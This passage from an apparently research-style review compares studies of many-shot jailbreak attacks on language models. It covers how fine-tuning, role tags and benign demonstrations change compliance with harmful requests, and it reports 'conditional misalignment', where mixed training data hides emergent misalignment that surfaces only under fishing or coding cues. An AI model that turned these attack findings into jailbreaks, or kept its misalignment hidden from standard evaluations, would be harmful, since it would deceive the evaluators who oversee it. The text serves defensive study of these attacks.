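Fine-tuning most clearly hurt the model's style. When the judges compared replies from long everyday conversations side by side, each preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 20% of the time. The fine-tuned model gave shorter explanations and used fewer lists. Its refusals improved, however, because it gave reasons instead of a stock apology. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the style.

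### Why the two studies disagree about the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter slopes to the made-up tags in the training data. They write that without these tags, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because varied tags prevent a model from learning to resist only one exact format. But the paper gives no figures for a model trained without the tags, so the size of their effect is unknown.

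Attack length is another obvious difference.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per attack in training | Up to 10 | 8 to 49 or 65 |
| Demonstrations per attack in testing | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Test attacks longer than training attacks? | Yes | No |

Anil and colleagues asked whether resistance to short attacks carries over to longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested no attacks longer than those they trained on, so we can't tell from their results. Length probably isn't the whole explanation. A model that had learned to resist ten demonstrations should at least have had a flatter curve up to ten, but Anil and colleagues describe the exponent as largely unaffected.

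The starting models also differed, because Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 against this attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations, and reports that this neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations. The 45% failure rate in the table shows that the 8-billion-parameter model's protection was far from complete. Still, 4,000 further examples may have been enough only because they built on earlier training of the same kind.

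The studies disagree less about role tags than they first appear to. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes didn't substantially affect the slope, but the attack seemed to become more effective. They tested this on insults, for which Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the same slope (−0.013) with real and made-up tags. The large benefit of removing tags appeared only for harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because a small model can't interpret unfamiliar tags, in which case larger models would benefit less.

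### When benign examples stop raising compliance

All the harmful training contexts in these experiments showed an assistant behaving badly throughout. For mixed prompts, the best evidence about training comes from Dai and Patel, who compared three successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The first had only supervised fine-tuning. The second added direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The final version added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

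The table gives b₂, the coefficient for benign demonstrations in Dai and Patel's regression, and what it implies when 31 of them are added.

| Version of OLMo | b₂ | p-value | 50% compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | about 10⁻³⁹ | 58% |
| Plus preference optimisation | −0.011 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Final version | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% |

After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Preference optimisation removed that effect, and the last training stage reduced compliance overall without restoring the effect. Judging by the published p-values, the effect changed between the first two versions by about ten times the standard error of that change, so the difference is itself statistically significant.

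A reasonable interpretation is that supervised fine-tuning taught OLMo a general habit of cooperating, which any helpful answer in the prompt could strengthen. Preference optimisation also shows the model examples of replies to avoid, which may have taught it to distinguish being helpful from complying with harmful requests. Dai and Patel describe the result only as a change in behaviour and leave open whether the model's internal representations changed in the same way. The comparison covers one family of models. The second stage used new training data as well as a new method, so the data could explain the difference.

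Preference optimisation took the effect of benign examples from harmful to roughly zero, but didn't make them protective. In Llama and Gemma, by contrast, benign examples clearly diluted the effect of harmful ones. Nobody has shown which part of those models' training produced this dilution.

### Better against harmful contexts, worse against harmless ones

Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model was less likely than the base model to give in to attacks after long runs of harmful demonstrations, but more likely to do so after harmless ones, where the base model had resisted well. They conclude that training on harmful examples alone may not prevent attacks that use long contexts.

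This looks like the opposite of the OLMo result, where later training reduced the damage from benign examples, but the two comparisons start at different stages of training. The base version of Llama had received no instruction tuning, while the earliest OLMo version already had some. If supervised fine-tuning creates a general tendency to cooperate, both findings could be right for the stages they cover.

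That can't fully explain why the results differ, because Dai and Patel also tested the finished Llama model and found that benign demonstrations lowered its compliance. The hostile instruction in most of Kim and colleagues' prompts is a more likely cause. Instruction tuning makes a model better at following instructions, including bad ones. Harmful demonstrations might then help the model detect an attack, while harmless ones do nothing to weaken the hostile instruction's effect.

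The base model's apparent resistance is also hard to interpret. A base model has no training in refusing, so when it doesn't answer a request, it may only have continued the text in some other way. The comparison would be more informative with an ordinary instruction and with intermediate versions of Llama. It would also help to test Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model on mixed and harmless contexts, since they tested harmful requests only after contexts that were all bad replies or all refusals.

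### Dilution in training data

Developers can also mix good and bad examples in the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this prevents the kind of emergent misalignment that harmful demonstrations caused in Gemini, and found that it can hide the misalignment instead of removing it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions, such as how to make money quickly, but misaligned answers appeared when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

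The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same eight questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% |

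Without the coding prompt, misalignment rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so a small amount of benign data made the models look safe on the standard test. With the coding prompt, most of the misalignment remained even with a large amount of benign data, and some remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code. For some questions, the rate was higher at intermediate mixtures than at 90% insecure code.

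Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model worse both in general and specifically in contexts that resemble those examples. Training on a mixture of bad and benign examples works against the general change, because that change causes errors on the benign ones. It doesn't correct a change that applies only to code, because such a change causes no errors on ordinary conversations.

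Benign data worked better when it came after the insecure code than when the two were mixed. GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, which was far below the rates for mixed data but still about ten times as high as without the prompt. All these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers call a toy setting.

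### Could dilution in a prompt hide the same problem?

The parallel suggests a weakness in how researchers measure dilution. Even if benign demonstrations lower the average compliance rate, the harmful ones might still have their full effect on requests that closely resemble them. Dai and Patel took most of their benign demonstrations from general conversations, which differ from the harmful demonstrations about as clearly as chat differs from code, so a model could easily learn a separate rule for each.

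But the results on training data don't show that this happens. Dubiński and colleagues measured bad answers to harmless questions, while Dai and Patel measured compliance with harmful requests. In a many-shot attack, the final request is itself harmful, so it already contains the cue that links it to the harmful demonstrations. Llama and Gemma still complied less often when the prompt included benign examples, so dilution in those models isn't limited to unrelated requests.

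Unlike training, a prompt also leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues compare harmful demonstrations to small training steps, but their comparison relies on a first-order approximation and doesn't establish that mixed prompts and mixed training data have the same side effects. The label experiments on Gemini and the small Llama model give a reason to doubt that they do, because labels worked in the prompt but barely helped in the training data.

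Researchers could test the idea by adding benign demonstrations and comparing how much compliance falls for final requests that closely resemble the harmful demonstrations and for those that don't. If it fell equally for both, the benign demonstrations would be weakening the attack. If it fell only for the dissimilar requests, the attack would still work on the similar ones, and an average over all requests would make the model look safer than it is.
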